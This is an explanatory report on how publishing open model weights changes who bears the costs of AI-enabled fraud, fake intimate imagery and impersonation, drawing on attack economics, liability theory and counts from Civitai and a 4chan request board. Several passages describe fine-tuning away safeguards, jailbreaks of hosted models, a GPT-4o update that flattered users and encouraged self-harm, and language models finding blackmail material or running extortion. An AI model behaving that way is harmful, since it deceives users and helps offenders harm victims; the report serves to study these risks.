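# How open release of generative AI changes who pays for its misuse

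## Open weights, misuse and the people who pay for it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it without the developer's help or knowledge. Such models now exist for text, images, video and voices, and companies, universities and hobbyists use them for many ordinary purposes. Other people use them to defraud strangers, make sexual images of people without their consent, or pose as someone else, and those harmed mostly had no part in the decision to publish the model. One claim about these releases is that they shift harm from institutions with strong defences, such as banks, to individuals with weak ones. This claim combines several propositions, and some could be true even if others are false.

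### Weights, and who holds them

A model turns an input, such as a written request, into an output, such as a picture. The output depends on the model's weights, a very long series of numbers that training adjusts over many examples. In a 2024 report, the US telecommunications agency NTIA described two options for a developer once the weights are finished. The developer can keep them private and let people use the model only through a website or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests), or it can publish them.

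A guarded model of this sort is a hosted model, which runs on the company's servers. Every request passes through those servers, so the company can check it, refuse it, record it or close the customer's account. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of other arrangements: some companies let customers adjust a hosted model without handing over the weights, and some publishers of weights also release the training data and code. (Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer keeps back the training data and code.) For misuse, the most important distinction on this scale is whether people can download the model.

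Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that set the downloadable models apart:

- Broader access: almost anyone can get the weights, and limits on who may use them are hard to enforce.
- Greater customizability: users can alter the model itself, well beyond what a hosted service permits.
- Local adaptation and inference: users can alter and run the model on their own hardware, so their data never reaches the developer.
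- Inability to rescind access: the developer can stop offering the weights but cannot revoke the copies that people already have.
- Inability to monitor or moderate use: the developer does not, by default, see what anyone does with the model.

The most important kind of customisation here is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a narrower purpose. It is cheap because somebody else has already paid for the initial training. Training Meta's Llama 2 text models took 3.3 million hours of computing on specialised chips, which Kapoor and colleagues priced at around $6 million. A clinic can fine-tune a model on medical notes, and someone with a folder of photographs of an ex-partner can fine-tune an image model to produce a variant that depicts that person on request. The skilled work has to happen only once. After the maker shares the variant, as Kapoor and colleagues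 point out, non-experts can use it far more easily than they could use Photoshop.

Fine-tuning also strips out safeguards. A hosted image generator may use a separate program to screen requests and pictures, as well as a model trained to refuse some requests. Anyone running a model at home can leave out the screening program, which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Trained-in refusals are harder to remove, but they argue that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so designers can at best make removal onerous. People have already fine-tuned the safeguards out of thousands of text models.

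Users get around the safeguards on hosted models too, with cleverly worded requests known as jailbreaks. Bengio and colleagues cite one project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. But the company behind a hosted model at least has a chance to notice and respond. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o produced excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that is downloaded over 3 million times a month and that nobody can recall.

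A developer can try to withdraw an open model, but others may still distribute copies. Microsoft published the text-to-speech model in its *VibeVoice* (2025) family on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later it removed the code, after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Yet Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf* page, under an account that is not Microsoft's, offers a larger version for download and gives instructions for cloning a voice from a sample recording. The page's terms forbid impersonating anyone without recorded consent, but a fraudster can ignore them.

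How much hardware and skill misuse takes depends on the size of the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates their misuse among well-resourced groups. (The framework comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models.) Faking a nude takes far less computing power and expertise. Kapoor and colleagues say that many prominent image models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, and NTIA noted that people make AI-generated sexual imagery of real adults and of children with open models well below 10 billion parameters, the size at which the US government began to count a model as potentially dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the gap in ability between the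 best open and closed models has narrowed considerably, and Bengio and colleagues put it at under a year. That gap hardly matters for intimate imagery, since small models released years ago already suffice.

The same five properties also bring benefits, and Kapoor and colleagues name five. More people get a say in what a model may do, instead of one company deciding for everybody. Businesses can build products on data too sensitive to send elsewhere. Scientists can study a model's inner workings and repeat each other's experiments on a version that no company will retire. Auditors and journalists can examine a model directly, although they can learn little about its training data from the weights alone. A wider range of models and suppliers reduces the market power of a few firms and makes it less likely that every system shares the same flaw. These benefits come from the same features of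 a release that enable misuse. For example, a hospital and a blackmailer can both run a model on their own machines so that no outsider sees what they are doing with it.

### Fraud, intimate imagery and impersonation

Fraud means deceiving someone for gain or to cause a loss. Generative AI can produce the message, voice or face used to deceive. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images or video of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. The concern here is mostly AI-generated NCII. Impersonation means presenting synthetic speech, video or writing as that of a particular real person.

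These categories overlap. A caller who clones a daughter's voice to ask her father for money commits fraud through impersonation. The father loses the money, and the daughter loses some control over her voice. An extortionist may threaten to publish a fake nude unless the victim pays. Impersonation still deserves its own category because it can hurt the person impersonated even when no money changes hands, as when a fake recording gets someone fired.

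Individual cases of fraud are well established. Bengio and colleagues cite executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. Systematic data remain scarce, partly because embarrassed victims keep quiet, so it is much less clear how often such fraud happens.

### What misuse costs, and who bears it

The cost of misuse is everything people lose or spend because of it, and it has four parts. Direct loss is the money the offender takes. Personal harm covers distress, illness and damage to a reputation or career. Repair is the work of putting things right, such as recovering an account, getting images removed or investigating the offender. Defence is what people and organisations spend to prevent further attacks.

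Studies of crime do not always count all four. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) includes distress in its definition of direct loss but mostly leaves it out of its sums, because distress is hard to measure and victims generally cannot sue for it. That is defensible for card fraud, but for NCII it would leave almost nothing to count. Repair is also hard to measure. A survey of 203 American victims of identity theft put the time each spent on it at 68 hours in 2009, even with expert help. Defence can cost far more than attackers earn, and an institution that loses nothing to them may still spend heavily on it. One network of hijacked computers, which sent a third of the world's spam in 2010, earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion.

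In *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, a study for the UK Home Office, Cornwell and Watkins (2026) estimate that fraud against individuals and businesses in England and Wales, with or without AI, cost £14.4 billion in the year to March 2024. Spending in anticipation of fraud accounted for £5.0 billion, about 83% of it related to fraud against businesses. The consequences of fraud accounted for £8.0 billion, 90% of it related to fraud against individuals. Businesses therefore bear most of the cost of defence and individuals most of the harm, though the method exaggerates this contrast because Cornwell and Watkins assume that individuals buy no protection. Fraudsters took £3.2 billion from individuals, less than the roughly £3.9 billion cost of emotional harm, lost work and health care.

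The cost bearer is the person or body that still carries the cost after refunds, insurance and legal remedies, and may not be the one who first bore it. A bank may refund a defrauded customer. Public bodies pay for police investigations and some of the treatment victims receive. A social media platform pays moderators to remove fake images, and a model host (a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, which stores and distributes models or runs them for visitors) may have to moderate the models themselves. The developer of a hosted model pays to screen requests, but a developer that publishes the weights largely avoids this expense because it never sees the requests. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether such a developer should be responsible for what others do with a modified copy. Cornwell and Watkins leave out refunds to avoid counting the same loss twice, so their figures show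 whom fraud hit, not who ended up paying.

### Extension, displacement and transfer

Talk of "shifting" harm to individuals can refer to three quite different processes.

Extension happens when misuse reaches people who were not worth the effort of attacking before, while attackers target institutions as much as ever. For example, a teenager who would never have learned photo editing to fake a nude of a classmate can now make one in minutes with a model someone else has prepared. The classmate is a new victim, and earlier targets are no safer.

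Displacement occurs when attackers give up on a defended institution and target individuals instead. For example, a gang that can no longer break into a bank's systems starts phoning the bank's customers, which shifts losses from the bank to its customers.

In a transfer, the loss stays the same but a rule or contract makes someone else pay it. British banks' reported losses from card fraud had dropped since 2008, and Anderson and colleagues suspected that some of the drop came from "more vigorous dumping of liability on merchants and cardholders".

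Individuals' losses could rise under any of these, so telling them apart also requires figures for institutions' losses and the total. Displacement is the only one in which attackers move harm from institutions to people. Extension may well be worse, because total losses rise and only the offender gains. A transfer in the victims' favour can hide either displacement or extension from anyone who looks only at who paid.

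### The claim as four links

Put so that evidence can count against it, the claim needs each of the following to be true:

1. Publishing weights makes misuse cheaper, in money, skill or the risk of getting caught.
2. The added misuse falls on people with weak defences.
3. Those people cannot pass the cost on to a bank, an insurer, a platform or a developer.
4. Open weights make the difference, and generative AI in general, hosted models included, would not have had the same effect.

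It is easy to forget to compare open models with hosted ones. A cloned voice does the same damage whether the software ran on the fraudster's laptop or on a company's servers, so if a hosted service would have cloned the voice just as readily, the open release added little risk. Kapoor and colleagues call this added risk the marginal risk.

The available evidence is patchy, and each kind bears on a different part of the question. Economic theory helps to predict who becomes worth attacking once attacks get cheaper, but it cannot establish that they did get cheaper. Counts of models and posts in abuse communities show which tools people use and whom they target. Tests of image tools show whether a hosted service would have refused the same request, which bears directly on the role of open weights. Loss statistics show who lost money but hardly ever which software the offender used, so they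 are little help in identifying the cause. Studies of scam operations can show whether a shortage of convincing voices and messages ever held scammers back. Surveys of victims record harms that don't appear on a bank statement, and changes in refund rules show how much of a loss victims can pass on once the law lets them.

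## Theory: why cheaper attacks reach people with weaker defences

A criminal who is after money will attack only if attacking pays on average. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes this condition as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain per attack and C is the cost. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding the victim and turning access into cash as well as the attack itself. In the simplest case, where an attempt either fails or brings in a fixed sum, attacking pays if the chance of success multiplied by that sum exceeds the cost.

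### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, a fraudster can target a firm or a private person. An attack on the firm succeeds 0.1% of the time and brings in $500,000 when it does, so each attempt is worth $500 on average. An attack on the person succeeds 1% of the time and brings in $5,000, so each attempt is worth $50 on average.

If each attempt costs $200, the fraudster attacks the firm and leaves the person alone, even though the person is ten times easier to fool. If software then writes the messages and imitates the voices, and the cost falls to $2, both targets are worth attacking. This is extension, because the person becomes a victim and the firm is no safer than before. Cheaper attempts also make poorer people worth attacking. At a 1% success rate, a $200 attempt is profitable only against someone with more than $20,000 to lose, while a $2 attempt is profitable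 against anyone with more than $200 to lose.

Suppose the firm starts phoning back on a known number before it makes any large payment, and this cuts the fraudster's chances to one in a million. An attempt on the firm is now worth 50 cents, less than the $2 it costs, so the fraudster stops attacking the firm but keeps attacking the person. The person was already worth attacking at $2, so this displacement adds to the person's risk only if the fraudster has a limited supply of something, such as time. A fraudster who can make only a few attempts a day will spend them on firms, at an average profit of $498 each, and turn to people, at $48 each, when firms are no longer profitable. A fraudster whose software does all the work can attack everyone at once, so automation makes extension more likely and displacement less likely.

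Skilled attackers seem to have been scarce. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that there have always been far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them, and that fear of arrest deterred some of those people. They expect AI to reduce both the shortage and the fear. It can do a skilled attacker's work and coach novices, and it can remove the personal habits and reused code that help investigators identify a culprit.

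### Why most people used to escape

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, tried to explain why most internet users ignore most security precautions yet are not regularly harmed. His explanation depends on how an attacker's costs grow with the number of people attacked. The cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, hardly rises as it reaches more people. Reaching twice as many costs far less than twice as much (C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), where C(N) is the cost of reaching N people). A non-scalable attack takes effort for every victim, so its cost grows in proportion to their number. A message that draws on facts about its recipient is non-scalable, and so is the long correspondence that begins when somebody answers a mass email promising a share of a fortune.

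An attacker who puts effort into each victim reaches far fewer people, and so has to choose richer ones. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley points out that wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. Everyone else is a poor prospect for this kind of attack. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley note that knowing a dog's name is occasionally enough to get into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

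Picking out the right victims is also difficult. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would yield a profit, and that the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. Herley shows that the attacker must then find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. For comparison, he gives figures by which a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more likely for a woman with cancer than for one without. If attempts became a hundred times cheaper, one success in 2,000 would be enough, and the attacker could break even using a much weaker sign, one only five times more common among profitable victims.

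Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that large language models (LLMs), the AI models that read and write text, can let attackers target many people while tailoring the attack to each one. They tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and almost a third of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found over 600, with an error rate below 5%. Without human help, it also found material for blackmail, including an executive's affair with a colleague. The conventional scan cost $1.50 and the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100, so some of these attacks were still too expensive to run widely in 2025, though prices were falling fast. Attackers can tolerate the model's mistakes, because if a tenth of attempts fail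 when it invents something, they lose only about a tenth of the value.

The cheap models in that comparison were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both hosted. The experiment is therefore evidence that generative AI brings ordinary people within attackers' reach, but it does not show whether published weights add anything. The prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), in which a language model runs an extortion attack from start to finish, cost about $0.70 a run at a hosted model's prices. Small open-weight models could push that towards zero, but saving seventy cents is trivial beside the wages of a criminal team. If open weights make attacks much cheaper, the saving has to come from something other than the price of running the model: a model that no longer refuses, no account for a company to close, and no company log for the police to request.

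Not every cost of an attack falls, either. Herley stresses that thieves who can get into an account still have trouble getting money out of it. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves with stolen passwords need "money mules", people who receive the reversible payment and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule lasts for one or two transactions, so the difficulty of recruiting them limits how much thieves can steal. A cloned voice may persuade a victim, but it doesn't obviously help with recruiting mules.

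The theory also applies to organisations, because a target's risk depends on what it has and how well it guards it. Many organisations are poorly guarded. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Such firms avoided harm because nobody bothered to attack them. On this theory, cheaper attacks threaten small businesses about as much as they threaten individuals.

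### Intimate imagery fits the model poorly

Herley's condition applies to crimes committed for money, and he leaves open which targets are most at risk from attackers with other aims. Much non-consensual intimate imagery falls outside the model because the maker often wants no money and has chosen the victim, perhaps a classmate or an ex-partner, before choosing the tool. Most people escape fraudsters because profitable victims are hard to find among millions, but an attacker who knows the victim and doesn't want money has no need to search or to cash out.

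A condition of the same form can still describe makers of fakes, who weigh revenge, status or gratification, rather than takings, against effort and the risk of punishment. But it leads to different conclusions. Making scams easier lets one fraudster work through more victims, whereas making fakes easier mostly increases the number of people who make them. The victim's wealth does not matter, and her caution hardly matters, because the maker needs only a photograph of her and does not have to deceive her. Displacement has no role, since a teenager who fakes a nude of a classmate would not have committed some other crime instead.

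Some attackers do seek money. A blackmailer who threatens to publish a fake fits Herley's condition well. So does someone who sells fakes, or a model fine-tuned to depict a particular woman, except that the money comes from customers rather than the victim.

### Why the costs stay where they fall

An externality is an effect of a decision on people who had no part in it. A developer that publishes weights may gain users, reputation and free improvements from outsiders. The losses from misuse fall on strangers, so the developer does not take them into account unless a law or contract requires it. Attackers ignore other people's losses on an even larger scale. Murphy and Stone cite the 2017 WannaCry attack, which locked hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded ransoms. It caused over $4 billion in losses and earned the attackers about $250,000.

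One remedy is to make the developer insure against the harm. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers that release weights, with premiums that rise with the danger of the model. The proposal concerns pandemics, where an insurer could test a model's knowledge of biology. Fraud would be harder to insure this way, because a claimant would have to show which model the fraudster used. Releases also have positive externalities, since they benefit hospitals, researchers and small businesses that pay the developer nothing. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but earned little from those benefits might publish too little. An article abstract on The ALI Adviser, a site about American law reform, favours negligence law for AI models partly because it can take such benefits into account.

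The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a different test, which puts the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, to give that party a reason to do so. The offender could prevent misuse most cheaply, by not committing it, but may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. Which of the other parties comes next is disputed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies the test to breaches of securities law and doubts that providers of AI tools are the cheapest avoiders. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that makers should usually design against error, because a safer design spares every user from constant care. It considers designing against malice often a waste, because a malicious user can react to the design and the designer cannot react in turn.

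That last premise holds for open weights but not for hosted models, whose owners can watch what users do and respond. It also means the cheapest cost avoider changes when the weights are published. Before release it may well be the developer, which can keep sexual images out of the training data or decide not to publish. Afterwards the developer can do very little, and prevention falls to model hosts, platforms, banks and the victims themselves, each of whom can stop only part of the misuse. A court that asked only who could prevent the harm most cheaply today would therefore overlook the developer, even if the developer could have prevented it most cheaply before release. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, objects to the common assumption that an open release brings automatic immunity, and compares it to the discredited doctrine that charities are not liable for the harm they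 do.

The victim bears the loss unless a rule shifts it to someone else, such as one that obliges a bank to refund its customer. The victim is usually also the party least able to afford a defence. In the worked example, to make a $2 attempt unprofitable, the firm must cut the fraudster's success rate 250-fold, while the person must cut it only 25-fold. Yet the firm is much more likely to succeed, because it can buy several defences and spread their cost over all its business.

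Defences multiply. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers a target with n defences, each of which fails with probability p, facing N separate attacks. The chance that at least one attack gets through is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Because p is raised to the power n, a few extra defences can offset a large increase in attacks. Even if each defence fails 43% of the time, six extra ones make up for a hundredfold increase. Three extra defences that each stop nine attempts in ten would cut attackers' success rate against the invented firm from one in a thousand to one in a million. The formula assumes that defences fail independently, which is doubtful in fraud. For example, a cloned voice that convinces the customer also defeats every later check that relies on asking the customer.

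A person has few such layers, and they take attention to maintain. Suppose the person in the example faces one attempt a year, with an expected loss of $50. Following security advice for 20 seconds a day takes about two hours a year, which at $25 an hour costs as much as the expected loss. Herley argued in a 2009 paper that people who reject security advice are entirely rational, because most of it takes more effort than its benefits are worth (quoted at length in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Rational Ignorance*, 2009). A bank, by contrast, can install one fraud filter for a million customers at a few dollars per customer.

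### How defence could catch up

The same economies of scale could also protect individuals. A phone maker, a bank or a platform can defend millions of people without their having to think about it. Murphy and Stone observe that heavy security spending by companies like Apple and Google already benefits the people who use their products. Defenders get the new tools too. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and fixed it before release.

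Some defences work by making attacks slower or more expensive again. Lohn notes that defenders can deliberately add delays, for example by throttling transfers or requiring a human's approval. Herley suggests charging a small sum per message, which would make spam non-scalable, or planting decoys, such as false victims who answer scam emails. These waste the scammer's time and make real victims harder to find. A language model could play thousands of false victims, so cheap generated text can make scams harder to run as well as easier.

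Whether defenders benefit when both sides invest more depends on how the returns change as investment grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model the search for unknown flaws in software. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them while the defender independently finds and fixes D, the attacker is left with A × (N − D)/N usable flaws on average. Suppose the system has ten flaws and both sides make equal efforts. If each finds one flaw, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5, and if each finds all ten, none. Growing investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, while many flaws remain unfixed, and helps the defender once few remain.

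This pattern occurs only if the defender can eventually cover every point of attack and can hold any one point by putting its full effort there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, because a ship cannot surround itself with a wall of interceptors. If each interceptor has a fixed chance of missing, doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the number of missiles that hit the ship.

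They leave phishing to future work, and fraud against individuals could favour either attackers or defenders. Payments look rather like the software case, since they pass through a limited number of banks that can check all of them. Scam calls look more like missiles, because a filter that misses one in twenty will let through twice as many when the calls double. The prospects are worse for fake intimate imagery, because the person depicted cannot stop a stranger's computer from producing it, and defenders can act only on its spread. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) warns that some capabilities may favour attackers however good the defenders' AI becomes. For example, a strong protein model might still be unable to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

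Other models give less hopeful results. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a unit of defensive AI can start out more effective than a unit of offensive AI, but this advantage can shrink because the defender's own spending raises the return on attacking. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) calculates the defender's best response at different costs of attack. When attacks are expensive enough, existing defences deter them and the defender buys nothing more. When attacks are cheaper, the defender pays both to find weaknesses and to recover faster. At the lowest cost in the range, all the extra money goes on recovery, which limits the damage while the attacks continue. Murphy and Stone raise the more basic objection that results about rising investment apply only to defenders who invest. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a defender who finds no flaws leaves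 the attacker free to use every flaw the attacker has found.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of defence to society as a whole. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability while taking as given what it can do and how far it has spread. It divides adaptation into avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or riskier; defence, which stops the use from doing its initial harm; and remedy, which limits the consequences. For a scam call in a cloned voice, avoidance might be a law against impersonation, defence might be a bank's pause on an unusual transfer, and remedy might be a refund. The paper lists intimate imagery among the harms that open-weight models have already caused, but it presents adaptation as a way to reduce such harms while keeping the benefits of openness.

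Their own precedents suggest that this can be slow. Smoking declined in Britain, but societies took decades to act on what they knew about it. For AI, Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts of this kind as uneven and largely untested. Somebody also has to pay for these efforts, and they can inconvenience honest people, as when customers wait for a bank to screen every transfer.

### What the data should show

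The size of a typical loss, like institutions' losses, helps to distinguish extension from displacement. If cheaper attacks have made poorer people worth attacking, the number of victims should grow faster than the total amount stolen.

| If this is at work | Individuals | Institutions | A further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | More victims, with smaller typical losses | Losses hold steady or rise | New victims have less money than earlier ones |
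| Displacement | Losses rise | Losses fall after defences improve | Known offenders change targets |
| Offence gains first, then defence | Losses rise, then fall | The same, but sooner | Attempts keep growing while fewer succeed |
| Societal adaptation | Losses hold steady or fall despite more attempts | Spending on defence rises | Customers of banks that act early fare better |
| Motives other than money | More victims, rich and poor alike | No matching change | More makers, many of whom know their victims |

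Loss figures can hide these patterns, partly because of refunds and partly because an attack that a bank deters leaves no loss to count. A fall in institutions' losses is also weak evidence of displacement unless individuals' losses rise at about the same time, since better defences alone could cause the fall.

The patterns in the table would be much the same whether offenders used open or hosted models. If open weights have an effect of their own, offenders should favour them for tasks that hosted services refuse, and misuse involving those tasks should grow after a capable open model is released. For tasks that hosted services perform just as readily, a new release should barely change the number of victims.

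## Measurements of model hosts and abuse forums

To study fake intimate imagery, researchers can count the fine-tuned model variants that people share on model hosts, and the requests and resulting fakes posted on some forums. These counts don't show the number of victims, because anyone can use a downloaded model in private. But both sources offer evidence about who the targets are and whether the makers rely on open weights.

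### Variants that depict real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, listed every model variant on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Almost all were for producing realistic pictures of an identifiable person, whose name usually appeared in the title. Four in five were LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that change what a model depicts without altering the model itself. Many uploaders reported needing as few as 20 photographs of the person, and a good home computer was powerful enough to make a LoRA.

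The finding that 96% of such variants target women comes from a separate sample. Hawkins and colleagues collected 15,349 of the more popular variants of two open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. From the names and descriptions, they judged that 2,083 variants were for depicting real people, of whom 2,008 appeared to be women. Of the 100 most downloaded variants on the Civitai list, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups.

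It is unknown how many of these variants people used for NCII. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they could not test what the variants would produce. About 14.5% of those on the Civitai list carried the tag "sexy", but only 77 carried "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit labels, since Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages. It did not clearly ban models that could produce such pictures, and one uploader's description mentioned training on explicit images. Civitai also let users offer payment for content they requested. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counts 289 such requests for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men, of which only 24 were openly sexual. However, a buyer who receives a model of an actress can use it for purposes the request did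 not mention.

Downloads are a poor measure of harm as well, because one download can lead to thousands of pictures or to none.

The uploaders do not appear to be running a business. Of the 2,804 accounts that had shared a "Celebrity" variant, half had shared only one, while a single account had shared 975. Tips for all the variants totaled roughly $1,500. This fits the earlier point that makers of intimate fakes often want something other than money.

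Upload dates help test the prediction that misuse grows after a capable open model is released. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and uploads of "Celebrity" variants jumped that month. By December they had reached almost 2,400 a month, and 44% of that month's Flux LoRAs in the sample depicted real people. The timing supports the prediction, but some of the jump may come from uploaders remaking old variants on a better model, which would mean more convincing fakes of the same actresses and not necessarily new victims.

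### Requests on a 4chan board

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied the fakes themselves, using 41 days of posts (27 January to 8 March 2026) from the Adult Requests board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation. Typically, someone posts an ordinary photograph of a person and asks for a nude or sexual version. Other users who have the models and hardware choose which requests to fulfil and post the results.

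The posts contained 49,874 media files, too many to sort by hand. One program picked out the sexual images. A second, from the company Hive, found those that AI had generated entirely, and a third looked for real photographs in which AI had replaced the clothes. Together they identified 15,902 images. Cui and colleagues also included all 8,203 videos, because over 98% of a random sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content, which brought the total to 24,105 items.

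Another program, built on Google's Gemini model, then classified each item by whether it depicted a celebrity, defined to include any influencer with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. It classified 55.8% of the items as depicting non-celebrities (53.5% of images and 60.3% of videos).

An even larger share of the requests, 12,615 of 16,876 (about three quarters), concerned non-celebrities. Cui and colleagues found a matching result for only 22.6% of all requests, though they matched mainly by face recognition and probably missed some matches.

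Most people on the board post anonymously, but 61 makers who posted under a name accounted for about a fifth of all the items, and the busiest posted 780. One of them accepted only targets whom the requester knew in real life, and others asked for the target's name and her relationship to the requester, which exposes her further. The overall share of non-celebrities therefore depends partly on the preferences of a few prolific makers.

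### From twenty photographs to one

The number of photographs that a tool requires limits who can become a victim. A tool that needs 20 clear photographs can easily be used against an actress, an ex-partner or anyone who posts constantly on Instagram. One that needs a single photograph can also be used against anyone pictured in a school yearbook or on a company's staff page. It also increases the number of people who could make images of each victim, because few people have 20 good photographs of a particular teenager, but everyone in her class can get one.

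Making a variant of an unknown person takes about as much work as making one of a star, but many people can share the star's. The variants on the Civitai list averaged about 430 downloads each. A variant of somebody's colleague may only ever have one user, who has to make it himself. A tool that needs only a single photograph removes the need to make a variant, so faking the colleague takes no more effort than faking the star. In Herley's terms, the attack changes from non-scalable to scalable.

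Earlier tools required more material and more skill. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) describes two communities devoted mainly to face-swapping: a forum that Reddit banned in 2018, and MrDeepFakes, a site that opened eight days later. Members traded "facesets", collections of images of one person's face, usually taken from videos. Most of the faces belonged to actors, musicians and other celebrities, who appear in plenty of footage. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that sellers there asked an average of $87.50 for a custom video. Makers on the 4chan board generally work for free, although some use their free work to advertise paid commissions.

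Some people wanted fakes of private individuals before the tools became easy to use. Han and colleagues found one buyer on MrDeepFakes who broke the site's rules by asking for a video of his own partner. He later thanked the seller, who had needed "just a few photos".

The change was also more gradual than a drop from 20 photographs to one suggests. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) places the turning point in 2022. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion that August, and a month later a new technique made it possible to teach a model someone's face from three to five pictures. Other techniques could turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual one. So although uploaders used 20 photographs to make a reusable variant, people could make a fake with fewer. Making a video from a single photograph became possible more recently, and Cui and colleagues think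 this explains why videos depict non-celebrities more often than images do.

### Have the targets changed?

Cui and colleagues describe a "significant shift" in targets, from 4.7% non-celebrities in earlier studies to 55.8% in theirs. But the two figures come from different kinds of places, so they do not measure change over time.

The origin of the 4.7% is unclear, because Cui and colleagues give it only in their abstract and cite no source. It may come from a misreading of Han and colleagues, who investigated the 1,942 people most often depicted on MrDeepFakes. In the body of their paper, 95.3% is the share of these people who were women, whatever their occupation. But their introduction describes the 95.3% as "women actors and musicians", which would leave 4.7% for everyone else. Han and colleagues found that 271 of the 1,942 people (14%) were not really celebrities. These people fell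 far below the site's own threshold for fame, and 29 of them had no online presence at all. In one case, 38 Guatemalan newscasters with few or no followers appeared in over 300 videos.

Even 14% is not a fair baseline for the 55.8%. MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities, although it hardly enforced the rule, while 4chan has no such rule. MrDeepFakes also required 100,000 Instagram followers, whereas Cui and colleagues used a threshold of 10,000, so someone with 50,000 would be a celebrity only by Cui and colleagues' definition. In addition, the 14% is a share of people, while the 55.8% is a share of images and videos.

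Cui and colleagues offer two reasons why non-celebrities make up so much of their material. Tools now need fewer photographs, and a request board shows whom users want to target, whereas a public gallery contains what makers think will attract viewers. Only the first reason describes a change over time, and the second would produce a large gap between MrDeepFakes and 4chan even if both had been measured in the same week.

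Comparing the 4chan board with itself at an earlier date is more informative. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied the same board from November 2024 to September 2025. They read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts and found that 86.1% were requests for synthetic NCII. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. *4chan as origin point for dissemination of non consensual intimate imagery*, a report by the think tank ISD, says that its analyst Leonie Oehmig also came across many requests about relatives, friends, colleagues and bosses. So ordinary people were probably already the main targets on this board a year before Cui and colleagues collected their data. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not calculate what share of the targets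 were ordinary people, so whether that share has grown since then is unknown.

| Place and period | Rule on targets | What the researchers counted | Share who were not celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrDeepFakes, up to November 2023 (Han and colleagues) | Celebrities only | The 1,942 people depicted most often | 14% |
| 4chan board, November 2024 to September 2025 (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro) | No rule about fame | 1,000 opening posts | Apparently a majority |
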